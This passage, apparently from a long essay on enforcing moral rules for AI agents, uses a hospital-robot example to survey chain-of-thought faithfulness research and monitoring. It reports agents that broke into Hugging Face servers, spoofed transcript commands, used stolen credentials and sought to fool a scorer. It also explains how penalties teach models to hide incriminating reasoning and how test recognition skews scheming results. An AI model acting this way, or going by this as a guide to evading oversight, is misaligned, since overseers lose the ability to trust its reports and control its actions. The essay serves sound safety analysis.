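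A robot that writes nothing breaks the rule about considerations but complies with the rules about ward types and harm. Because the robot could comply by leaving things out, the hospital should also require it to explain how its action will open the door.

### A benchmark for moral reasoning

*MoReBench* (2025) grades language models' moral reasoning in much the same way. The benchmark is a standard set of 1,000 moral dilemmas. In some, a person asks for advice, and in others, an AI agent has to decide for itself. For each dilemma, an expert in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning, and another expert reviewed them. Each of the 23,018 criteria has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important).

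Reasoning scores 100 if it meets every positive criterion and no negative one, and 0 if it meets every negative criterion and no positive one. Suppose the hospital writes three criteria: the reasoning mentions that patients are asleep (+2), considers waiting (+2), and relies on patients waking up to get the door open (−3). If the robot mentions that patients are asleep, never considers waiting and relies on the sensor, it earns 2 points for the first criterion and 3 for avoiding the negative one. That is 5 of the 7 available points, or a score of about 71.

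The criteria are meant to grade the reasoning separately from the verdict. To check this, experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions in the same 30 cases. The arguments for each side averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

GPT-oss-120b, an open language model, grades the responses. Measured against human labels, its F1 score, which falls with both missed and false detections, was at least 76 out of 100 for every group of responses. The human experts also disagreed at times, and their agreement was 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

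On average, fourteen models from 2025 satisfied 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 47.9% of those about integrating conflicting considerations. (These averages are from the paper's table of results; its text gives 77.5% and 41.5%.) Scores had almost no correlation with the models' results in maths or coding. In several model families, the smaller models scored higher, perhaps because they wrote longer reasoning and so had more chances to meet a criterion.

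Fewer than 9% of the criteria have negative weights, so the benchmark provides much more evidence about whether models raise the right considerations than about whether they avoid forbidden reasons. It also doesn't test whether the reasoning determined the answer. A model could write excellent moral reasoning for a decision it reached in some other way.

### What a faithful reason must do

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, propose four criteria for when a model's written reasoning, or "chain of thought", explains its answer. For the robot, they would be:

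- **Causal relevance.** Changing a step in the reasoning would change the decision.
- **Causal dependence.** The decision comes from the reasoning, and the robot didn't write the reasoning to fit a decision it had reached for other reasons.
- **Completeness.** The reasoning leaves out nothing that was critical to the decision.
- **Soundness.** The steps follow proper standards of reasoning.

Soundness is partly a separate matter. As Barez and colleagues acknowledge, a model can reason badly and still report its reasoning accurately.

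### Planting a hint

Testers can check completeness by adding something to a prompt that changes the model's answer and seeing whether the model mentions it. In an example described by Barez and colleagues, Turpin and colleagues (2023) reordered the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the position, and when they chose wrong answers, they wrote detailed arguments for them.

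Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two models trained to reason before answering. They used six kinds of hint, including an expert's opinion, the model's own earlier answer and a leaked answer key. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also depended on the type of hint. Models acknowledged following an earlier answer in 35.5% of cases and an expert in 53.9%.

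These percentages depend on how the grader decides what counts as an acknowledgment. Young reports that three automated methods, applied to the same 10,276 cases, gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

Models may also be more open in their reasoning than in their answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer suggested by a hint, searching the reasoning and the answer separately for words related to the hint.

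| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
| --- | --- |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Both reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest acknowledgment rate in *Lie to Me*, but here, in 92.5% of cases, it mentioned the hint only in its reasoning. A hospital that reads the robot's log line but not its reasoning could miss many such mentions.

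The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The keywords include "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can easily appear in an ordinary science answer, and the reasoning is usually much longer than the answer, so it is more likely to contain them by chance. Some models would presumably have made the same mistake without the hint. Still, the difference between 55.4% and 0.5% is so large that the general pattern is probably real.

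The hospital could use planted hints to test its rule about ward types. It would give the robot pairs of briefings that differ only in whether the ward is public or private, and repeat each pair several times in case the robot's behavior is partly random. If the robot consistently waits outside private wards and uses its horn outside public ones, but never mentions the type of ward, it is breaking the rule and its stated reasons don't show it.

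To test the rule about harm, the hospital could add "patients here call a nurse when they wake up" to the briefing for a door without a sensor. If this leads the robot to use its horn, it is probably relying on the patients to wake up and call a nurse, whatever reasons it writes down.

If a planted hint changes the decision and the reasoning doesn't mention it, the reasoning is incomplete. But even if the robot mentions the hint, it may leave out other influences that the tester didn't think of. In a study by Cornish and Rogers that Young describes, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Barez and colleagues cite Zaman and Srivastava's warning that these tests can also overstate unfaithfulness.

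### Altering the reasoning

Another way to test whether the reasoning is faithful is to change it and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it. The effect on the answers varied considerably between tasks.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tried to find out why. They took questions a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. For example, they might change a 2 to a 7, or insert a confident statement that a wrong option was correct. The model could ignore the change, correct it explicitly or follow it to a wrong answer.

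They ran this 21,238 times on Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small open model from Google, using school maths problems (GSM8K), questions on many academic subjects (MMLU) and hard reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard).

| Questions | Accuracy before the change | Ignored the change | Corrected it | Followed it to a wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
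| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The harder the questions were for the model, the more its written steps affected its answers. On easy maths problems, it nearly always reached the right answer regardless of what its reasoning contained.

The table's comparison doesn't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the alteration, because the maths problems had altered numbers and the other questions had altered claims. Jia and Mu therefore ran the missing combinations. Altered claims led to wrong answers in 6.5% of cases on the easy maths problems, while altered numbers did so in 64.5% on hard arithmetic. The difficulty of the task mattered much more than the type of alteration.

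The pattern also held for a Llama model but was weaker for a small model trained to reason, which followed fewer errors. The division between ignoring and correcting a change is less reliable. The share of recovered answers that the automated judge classed as ignoring the change ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on its instructions.

Altering a step in a robot's written reasoning tests whether the reasoning constrains its answer, not whether it accurately describes what happens inside the model. If the robot follows the altered step, it is evidently using its written reasoning. If it recovers without comment, the altered step wasn't necessary. If it explicitly corrects the step, it has at least read its own reasoning and responded to it.

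Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure the importance of each step without altering it. They stop the model just before a step and let it finish 50 times, then do the same just after the step. The importance, or "advantage", of step *a* after the text *s* is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where V(s) is the probability of reaching the original answer before the step and Q(s, a) is the probability after it. Suppose the robot chooses the horn in 20 of 50 continuations before it writes "the patients will call a nurse", and in 45 of 50 after it. The advantage of that sentence is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, so the expected nurse makes a large difference to the decision.

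It is hard to judge by reading whether a written thought affected the outcome. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote, in very similar words, that it might have made an error. The first remark changed nothing, while the second raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Du and colleagues asked language models to pick out the important steps from the text alone. The more capable models beat a simple baseline but fell well short of what was possible. The hospital's grader would face the same problem with the rule about considerations, since "I have thought about the sleeping patients" looks the same whether or not it affected the decision.

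### Predicting what the robot would do elsewhere

A stated reason usually implies something about how the agent would act in other situations. If the robot writes that it is sounding its horn to trigger the door's sensor, it should keep quiet at a similar door that has no sensor. It should keep quiet outside an empty ward if its stated reason is that the patients will call a nurse. A tester can compare these predictions with what the robot does.

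Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, automate this test. They give a second language model, the simulator, the original question, the first model's reasoning and answer, and a changed question. The simulator predicts the first model's answer to the changed question, and the reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right. A control simulator gets the original answer but not the reasoning. If it predicts equally well, the reasoning didn't help the first simulator predict the answer.

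They also use the test for training. When a model's reasoning leads the simulator to a wrong prediction, the model rewrites the reasoning until the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the rewritten version more likely and the original less likely. For instance, if a professor's opinion changed the answer, the model states this in the rewritten reasoning.

With gpt-oss-120b, training raised the score for detecting a planted hint's influence by about 35 points out of 100. The score is the geometric mean of the share of influenced answers detected and the share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared, so a simulator that suspects every answer scores zero. The improvement was much larger than from telling the model how it would be tested or having it reason for longer. On more general changes to the question, such as asking about a different entity or swapping "most" for "least",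 training improved predictions by only about 2 points.

Training for this kind of consistency helped a lot with hints and only slightly with reasons in general. The improvement also didn't extend to hints *against* an answer. A robot trained this way might admit that it used its horn because the night manager approved, but not that it kept quiet because the manager disapproved, though the hospital would want to know about both. Hase and Potts included everyday moral questions and questions about justice, but they didn't test whether a harm was a means to an end.

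Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, see this as part of a broader approach in which developers train models on the relations between their answers as well as on each answer. A model's description of itself should match its behaviour in the cases it describes. Developers can correct the description or change the behaviour, and for a moral rule the choice matters. If the robot from version C writes "I like waking patients", its reasoning is consistent with its behaviour. The hospital can apply its rule only if the robot is truthful, but the rule still has to forbid that reason.

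### Looking inside the model

A model's internal activity can contradict its stated reasoning. Barez and colleagues describe experiments by Lindsey and colleagues, who traced which internal features contributed to a model's answers. In one, they gave a model a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote what looked like a derivation, but internally it had worked backwards from 4 to choose an intermediate value that would produce it. In another, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it did this, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, as taught in school.

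Someone who read only the text would not see either error. For the robot, this method could in principle show that the expected nurse led it to use the horn, even though it wrote about a sensor. But tracing is labour-intensive and works on one example at a time, so it would suit investigating a serious incident better than checking every delivery.

Probes like those in the Sokoban studies take less compute. Young cites work by Boppana and colleagues (2026) in which probes suggested that models often settle on an answer early and then keep writing as if they were still deciding. Jia and Mu trained probes to predict whether Gemma would ignore, correct or follow an altered step. The probes' measured accuracy fell from 99.9% to 75.0% when Jia and Mu replaced labels that partly reflected the type of alteration with better ones. A hospital that trained a probe to detect "using patients as a means"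 could make the same mistake if all its positive examples involved, say, doors without sensors.

Jia and Mu also tried to change Gemma's behaviour by editing its activity along the directions that the probes had found. The strongest edit changed the outcome in only about a quarter of the cases where the model had followed an error.

### Whether written reasoning explains anything

Barez and colleagues conclude that written reasoning isn't enough to explain a model's answer unless someone verifies it separately. They worry that people rely on it anyway. An automated classifier found that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought depended on the reasoning being faithful, including 14 of 35 medical papers.

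Other researchers are more optimistic. Du and colleagues report that Emmons and colleagues (2025) and Von Arx and colleagues (2025) find that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't do the task without it. This may be because a model that needs written reasoning to form a plan has to write down at least some of the plan. Young describes an argument by Baker and colleagues that reasoning can be useful for monitoring even if it doesn't exactly match the model's internal processes, so long as it correlates with dangerous behaviour.

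These positions are largely compatible. Barez and colleagues recommend continuing to use written reasoning for communication and monitoring, but they object to treating it as proof. If the hospital robot writes that it will wake the patients so that they call a nurse, that is a good reason to stop it. If it writes only about the sensor, that is a much weaker reason to conclude that it isn't relying on the patients, because models often omit what influenced them. The grader is therefore better at detecting violations than at ruling them out.

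Jia and Mu are more pessimistic. They argue that on easy tasks the reasoning carries no signal, while on hard tasks errors spread before any monitor can intervene. The problem with hard tasks seems less serious if the robot has to wait for approval, because the grader can read both the reasoning and the decision before the horn sounds, even though an error may have spread from one to the other. Checking each action this way would be harder for an agent that takes thousands of actions an hour.

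### Which moral decisions need written reasoning

*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that writing out reasoning helps models mainly with maths and symbolic logic and often makes little difference to commonsense questions. Many moral decisions are closer to commonsense questions. For example, a capable model doesn't need several paragraphs to conclude that it shouldn't wake a ward to deliver a newspaper. The reasons it writes may reasonably justify the decision, but the decision probably doesn't depend on them.

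Rules over stated reasons work particularly badly for bias. An agent can favour private wards without calculating anything, so the preference can affect its decision without appearing in its written reasons. The hospital should test its rule about ward types by comparing decisions across pairs of briefings, and treat the written reasons as secondary.

Written reasoning is more informative when the moral question depends on a long plan. Suppose the robot has to make eight deliveries before 3 a.m., some doors have unreliable sensors, and it has to limit how many patients it wakes. It would have to keep track of deadlines, routes and likely disturbances. If it relied on woken patients to bring a nurse who would open the fifth door, its written reasoning would probably mention the nurse. The rule against using harm as a step is therefore easier to check in a complicated plan than at the single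 shut door in version A, where the robot could work out the whole plan without writing anything.

Some calculations are easy enough for a model to do without writing them down. If one route has a 50% chance of waking 12 patients and another is certain to wake 5, the expected numbers woken are 0.5 × 12 = 6 and 5. A capable model can compare these without writing, much as Gemma solved school maths problems despite the errors in its reasoning. Because a calculation that is hard for one model may be easy for another, the hospital would have to repeat its tests whenever it replaced the robot's model with a better one.

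Moral dilemmas on which a model has no settled view are more complicated. Among the MMLU subjects, Jia and Mu found that altered steps misled Gemma most often on "global facts", at 53.7%, compared with 7.5% on high-school psychology. Global-facts questions mostly require knowledge, not long calculations, so Gemma was probably easier to mislead because it was unsure of the answers. If the robot is equally unsure whether to wake one patient to comfort another, its reasoning may well decide what it does. But something else may have determined which considerations it wrote down first.

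The hospital can find out which cases need written reasoning by having the robot decide some without it. If the decisions stay the same, the reasoning wasn't necessary, and the grader should give it little weight in similar cases.

### Comparing the plan with what the robot did

The robot could also submit a plan for approval before it acts, such as "wait at the pharmacy door until 2:15, then sound the horn once". The hospital can then compare the plan with a record of what the robot did. It should look for unplanned actions, planned actions that never happened, and differences in timing. Some differences will have innocent causes, such as a trolley left in the corridor, so the robot should submit a new plan when circumstances change.

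This comparison shows whether the robot carried out its plan, but not why it chose that plan, since the robots in A, B and C would all submit the same one. It is most useful for a longer plan that lists each step, because the robot then can't get approval for a harmless route and quietly take another.

The robot must also be unable to alter the record. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), some of these agents found a way to run one command while the transcript showed another. In one test, the recorded command should have printed "REAL", but the output was "SPOOFTEST" because a hidden command had run instead. METR, which evaluates AI models, found altered commands in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.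 They all appeared to be small experiments, though METR couldn't rule out subtler alterations. For the hospital robot, a separate device that records the sound in the corridor would be safer than a log that the robot writes itself.

### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

METR also used the agents' reasoning to work out why they attacked. OpenAI had given them tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Many of the tasks were impossible. Agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to leave each other messages. About 1,200 used the resulting message board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

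METR concluded that the agents' attack on Hugging Face "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that would grade them, rather than by stealing the answers to their tasks. It would be hard to tell the motive from the actions alone, since breaking into servers and copying private data could serve either purpose.

METR's evidence came from the transcripts, which included the agents' raw reasoning, and from more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. The agents had already worked out how the flags were generated, so they could produce a correct one for any task. But they believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify any agent that hadn't obtained the flag through the specified weakness. So they wanted to know how the scorer worked and how to fool it, and hoped that other ExploitGym runs stored at Hugging Face would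 help. OpenAI's scorer didn't actually make this check, so they could have submitted the flags they already had. Without the reasoning and messages, METR would have found it very hard to discover that a false belief explained so much of the agents' behavior.

There are some grounds for taking this reasoning seriously. The agents worked on difficult problems, some of them for days, so they probably needed to write down much of their thinking. Their messages and conduct also fitted the explanation, as they had spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer before the attack began. Many of them wanted to tamper with the record of their actions, but METR found that they didn't seem interested in manipulating their reasoning.

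The case also shows a weakness in the rule about considerations. METR reports that agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their peers. Their reasoning might have satisfied a rule requiring them to consider whether an action was authorised. The hospital's rule would need to specify what the robot must do if patients are asleep and the medicine can wait, as well as requiring it to consider those facts.

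METR was fairly cautious about its conclusions, and says it is less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. One of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, wrote that they had "only scratched the surface of what these agents did and why" (quoted in Defense One, 2026). Three researchers had six days at OpenAI to study transcripts that were often millions of tokens long, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which made mistakes that may not all have been noticed. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also behind about 5% of the attackers, and it often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an attacker had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent-sounding description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

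The investigators also had no access to the unreleased model behind about 95% of the attackers, so they couldn't plant hints, alter its reasoning or test what it would have done if, for example, it had known that the scorer wouldn't read its transcripts. Their account of the motive is the best explanation of a large body of evidence, but nobody has tested it experimentally.

OpenAI can use a trace rule to forbid agents from breaking into other companies' servers without knowing their motive. Knowing the motive matters more for preventing another attack. If the agents wanted answers, OpenAI could keep solutions out of their reach. If they wanted to fool the scorer because their tasks were impossible, removing those tasks would probably help more.

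## Enforcing the rule without rewarding false plans and reasons

The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote freely about their motives, and METR found that they didn't seem interested in manipulating their reasoning. But a robot has an incentive to manipulate its reasoning if its deliveries depend on what it writes. If the hospital allows the horn when the robot cites the door's sensor but not when it cites the patients, the robot delivers more medicine by citing the sensor, whether or not the door has one.

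The robot doesn't need to be cunning for this to happen. Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, so if it rewards harmless-sounding reasons more than honest ones, the robot will come to write more of them. Even if the robot's stated reasons were decent evidence at first, they become worse evidence once the hospital acts on them.

### Directing the intention

Catholic writers on morals argued about this problem in the seventeenth century. The mathematician Blaise Pascal attacked how the Jesuits handled it in his *Provincial Letters*, which Law and Religion Forum (2015) describes as a polemic in defence of Jansenism, a rival Catholic movement. Many of the letters are dialogues with a Jesuit priest whose verbal tricks Pascal ridicules.

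In the seventh letter, the priest explains the method of "directing the intention", which lets someone do a forbidden thing if he fixes his mind on a permitted purpose. The Church forbade duelling, for example, but a gentleman who had received a challenge could go to the agreed field, intending only to take a walk, and defend himself if his opponent attacked. To anyone watching, he would look like a man going to a duel. Pascal's priest doesn't fairly represent what most Jesuits taught, but his method works against any rule that relies on people's own account of what they intend.

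Elizabeth Anscombe, a Catholic philosopher who defended double effect, made a similar complaint. *War and Murder* (Anscombe 1961) argues that Christian ethics can't do without the distinction between intended and foreseen effects. Suppose an innocent person will die unless you do something wicked. If you were answerable for everything you foresee, refusing would make you a murderer, and no prohibition could be absolute. But she thinks people have repeatedly abused the principle since the seventeenth century, and she calls the result "double-think about double effect".

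Anscombe blames a mistaken theory of intention. If an intention is an inner act that people can perform at will, anyone can make an action lawful by "making a little speech" to themselves about what they mean to be doing. A servant may then hold the ladder for his criminal master, so long as he only means to avoid losing his job, and a bomber pilot can destroy a city and regard the deaths as accidental. Anscombe knew a Catholic boy who was puzzled when his schoolmaster said it was accidental that the victims were in Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

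Anscombe answers that people who choose a means to an end intend that means, whatever they tell themselves. An outsider who knows the end and how the action is supposed to reach it can therefore work out much of what someone intends without asking. She admits that a means is sometimes hard to separate from what inevitably comes with it, but she doesn't think this is so when a city is obliterated.

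### What an agent can falsify in a plan check

The deletion test removes the step of waking the patients from the robot's plan and checks whether the door still opens. This is along the lines Anscombe suggests, and it doesn't rely on the robot to say whether waking them was a means. An agent can still get a false result by declaring the wrong goal or by relying on errors in the world model.

The robot in version C wants the door open and the patients awake. If it declares only the first goal, its plan becomes identical to the one in B, where waking the patients is a side effect, and it passes. The robot in A can't pass as easily, because its door opens only when woken patients call a nurse. Its plan fails as long as the open door is its goal and the model includes the nurse.

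The robot could declare a different goal, however. "Horn on" won't work, because Lindner and colleagues require at least one goal fact to be good and the horn is worth 0. But if the model also contains a well-stocked pharmacy with a positive value, the robot could declare that its goal is for the pharmacy to be stocked. That fact is good, holds at the end, and doesn't depend on anyone waking up, so sounding the horn "in order to" have a stocked pharmacy meets all five of their conditions for double effect.

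The simplest remedy is for the hospital's dispatch system to set the goal. If the robot has to choose its own goal, the checker can also run an empty plan, in which the robot does nothing. If the declared goal is achieved anyway, the robot doesn't need its horn to achieve it, and the checker should reject the plan. This test exposes the excuse about the pharmacy. It also catches the robot in C at a door that is already open, where "door open" would be true without the horn. C's false goal still passes the check at shut doors with sensors. But the robot in B would sound its horn there too, so the patients are no worse off unless the robot in C starts choosing routes with more shut doors.

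The world model is harder to protect. The hospital should write it and prevent the robot from editing it, since otherwise the robot could add a sensor to it. But a planner can exploit mistakes in the model without falsifying anything. If its task is to find the fastest plan that passes the check, and that plan passes because of a gap in the model, the planner will still return it.

The deletion test has a gap of this kind, since it rejects a plan that wakes one ward to bring the nurse but passes a plan that wakes two. A planner with an adjustable horn might therefore turn up the volume to wake both wards. The hospital could notice such gaps by looking for kinds of plan that became common only after it introduced the check.

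### What an agent can falsify in its stated reasons

A check on stated reasons depends entirely on what the agent reports. The robot in A can pass one just by stating a different reason, whereas to pass a sound plan check it needs another way through the door. The hospital can expose an invented sensor by comparing the stated reason with the building plans. But if the door has a sensor that works one night in ten, "sounded horn to trigger the door sensor" is hard to fault, even though the robot was mostly relying on the patients.

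The hospital can make such claims less useful to the robot by attaching conditions to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Walzer has argued convincingly that people who foresee harming others as a side effect must accept extra risk, or give up some of the benefit, to keep the harm small. For the robot, this could mean using the quietest blast that triggers a working sensor. If that blast is too quiet to wake anyone, the door will stay shut for a robot that falsely claims to be relying on a sensor. The condition applies to what the robot does, so the robot can't avoid it by giving a better excuse.

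### How much a flag or a clean statement is worth

An invented example shows how enforcement can change the value of stated reasons. Suppose 2% of a robot's plans use harm as a means, and 40% of those plans say so in the robot's reasoning. The grader flags all the plans that say so, and also wrongly flags 1% of innocent plans. Then suppose that training cuts the disclosure rate from 40% to 5% without changing the plans themselves. For 10,000 plans, the figures are:

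| Disclosure rate | Grader's result | Bad plans | Innocent plans | Chance that the plan is bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | Flagged | 80 | 98 | 80 / 178 ≈ 45% |
| 40% | Clean | 120 | 9,702 | 120 / 9,822 ≈ 1.2% |
| 5% | Flagged | 10 | 98 | 10 / 108 ≈ 9% |
| 5% | Clean | 190 | 9,702 | 190 / 9,892 ≈ 1.9% |

Before the training, a flag raises the probability of a bad plan from 2% to about 45%, which is more than enough reason to stop the robot and investigate. A clean statement only lowers it to 1.2%. After the training, a flag raises it to about 9%, and a clean statement barely changes it.

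The hospital should therefore let stated reasons count against a robot more than for it, because bad plans so often go unmentioned. This wouldn't hold for every agent. If the robot disclosed 99% of its bad plans, only 2 of the 200 would look clean, and a clean statement would lower the probability of a bad plan to about 0.02%. Tests with planted hints suggest that current models disclose far less than that.

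The total number of flags is also misleading. It falls from 178 to 108 after the training, although the robot still makes 200 bad plans. Flags would have fallen to the same number if disclosure had stayed at 40% and the training had cut the bad plans from 200 to about 20, since 0.4 × 20 + 0.01 × 9,980 ≈ 108. The hospital can't tell from the flags alone whether the training prevented nine-tenths of the bad plans or only taught the robot to disclose fewer of them.

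### How penalties can hide bad reasoning

The drop to 5% was an assumption, but researchers have seen the same kind of effect in real models. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, presents written reasoning as a promising way to monitor agents that were learning increasingly complex and hard-to-detect ways of cheating in training. It also shows that a model penalised for bad reasoning may learn to leave out the incriminating thought and misbehave anyway. OpenAI therefore adopted a policy against grading models' reasoning directly in training.

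Keeping the reasoning out of the reward formula isn't enough if the reasoning still determines which plans are penalised. Suppose the hospital penalises only the act of using patients, but detects it only by reading the robot's reasons. It will penalise the 80 bad plans whose reasons mention using patients and miss the other 120. A robot that makes the same plans but leaves this out of its reasons avoids the penalty. The hospital could produce a similar effect without training by comparing several models and buying the one with the fewest flags. To avoid this, it has to base penalties and purchases on evidence the robot doesn't write, such as the plan check or a recording from the corridor.

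Even developers that want to keep reasoning away from the reward sometimes fail. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines a case in which OpenAI's automated graders had access to recent models' reasoning during some of their training. OpenAI presented evidence that this hadn't damaged its ability to monitor the models, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis.

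Anthropic has had several similar accidents. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that one technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function and affected three models before anyone noticed. An earlier error had also affected one of these models, Opus 4.6, and Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its development process after finding it. A written policy doesn't rule out such mistakes, so a hospital buying a robot should ask the developer for records of what the graders could see.

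### GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's training guidelines

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra and warned that its reasoning was harder to monitor. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's technical report, which describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from previous models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information there. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. Overall, the company found Astra less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

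It isn't clear what caused the decrease, so Astra isn't a proven case of penalties hiding bad reasoning. Astra uses looped transformers, which run the same layers of a network repeatedly and can do more of their work without writing anything. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) feared that other companies would take the technique further, until models' reasoning became completely opaque. They weren't necessarily worried that it had made Astra itself harder to monitor. The Stack reports that OpenAI denies that the architecture caused the decrease.

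OpenAI also reports that in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. Better conduct probably explains part of the difference, since Astra also did better in tests of whether it stays within its authorised scope. But if the monitors relied partly on the models' written reasoning, a model that wrote down less incriminating material would also get fewer flags. Tests that score a model's actions are therefore better evidence of its conduct than the number of flags.

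Later that month, OpenAI published guidelines for training advanced models. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. They also recommend that developers keep agents' transcripts in tamper-proof storage, penalise models that exploit their test environments, and track how often models recognise tests.

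The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would go further and treat a model's intent to misbehave as an incident, even if the model never acts on it or something stops the attempt. This amounts to a rule about intentions, and written reasoning would often be the only evidence that a model had broken it. The rule could work if each incident led to an investigation. If an incident also reduced the model's reward, the model would learn to stop writing down its intentions.

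Developers may soon face a similar incentive. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has proposed industry-wide limits on capability. To exceed the first limit, a company would have to meet criteria focused on how well people can monitor its models. The company would then benefit from reasoning that looks easy to read, whether or not it reveals anything. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets a more demanding standard by defining monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. To measure that, testers need cases where they already know the model misbehaved.

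### Rewarding accurate reasons

A developer could reward a model for reporting its reasons accurately, even if the reasons are bad. Hase and Potts do this with their counterfactual training, and they deliberately take no position on what counts as a good reason. For example, a model may keep deferring to a professor's opinion as long as it admits to doing so.

To apply this in the hospital, the developers could run the robot twice on each briefing, with and without the sentence "patients here call a nurse when they wake up". If removing the sentence changes the decision, the robot has to mention it in its reasoning. "I am counting on the patients" would then get the same reward as "I am counting on the sensor", as long as it was true.

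Hase and Potts compared their method with an earlier one that rewrites only the reasoning in which a monitor missed a hint's influence. Their method raised the monitoring score by 27 points out of 100, compared with 5 for the earlier one. However, their tests used questions with only two possible answers, so if a hint changed the answer, the model had either agreed or disagreed with it. Scoring a robot that chooses among dozens of routes would be harder. Developers can also test only the influences they think to vary.

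Rewards for accuracy can conflict with enforcement. Suppose the robot earns 1 for an accurate account and 3 for a delivery, and the hospital cancels any delivery for which the robot admits to relying on patients. The robot earns 1 if it admits this and 3 if it hides it, so it will learn to hide it. If the plan check instead blocks the horn regardless of what the robot writes, the robot loses the delivery but can still earn 1 for an honest account.

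### Deliberative alignment and the anti-scheming test

Deliberative alignment teaches a model to reason about written rules before it responds. OpenAI says this method lets its models o3 and o4-mini reason about the company's safety policies when they receive a potentially unsafe request. Developers first train the model on examples of reasoning that recalls and applies the relevant rules. They then use reinforcement learning to reward responses that comply. The model learns the content of the rules, so users don't have to include them in every request.

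This could help with a rule such as "don't get a door open by waking patients". A robot that understood the rule might apply it to a case nobody had listed, such as switching on the ward's lights so that someone would get up and complain. But the training also teaches the robot what compliant reasoning sounds like, so the robot's conduct is better evidence that the training worked than its stated reasons are. If it quotes the rule before both good and bad plans, the quotation doesn't help the hospital tell them apart.

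In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, examined whether this training reduces scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developers don't share. They trained versions of o3 and o4-mini on principles against covert action and tested them in scenarios unlike those used in training. Covert actions became much rarer but didn't disappear.

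The main difficulty in interpreting this result is that the models often recognised that they were being tested. The researchers found evidence that this recognition itself reduced covert behaviour, so they couldn't rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

Suppose a model acts covertly in 10% of the tests it doesn't recognise and in none of the tests it does. If it recognises 20% of tests before training, testers measure a rate of 0.8 × 10% = 8%. If it recognises 80% after training, they measure 0.2 × 10% = 2%. The measured rate falls by three-quarters, although the model acts covertly as often as before in situations it doesn't recognise as tests.

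OpenAI sensibly advises developers to track whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that block further progress. But one of the main ways to find out is to read a model's reasoning, and a model that learns to leave out remarks about being tested could meet the threshold while recognising just as many tests. The hospital could reduce this problem by making its tests resemble ordinary nights, with real briefings and real doors, and comparing the results with recordings from nights without tests.

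### An order of checks

It makes sense to start with the checks whose evidence the agent has least control over.

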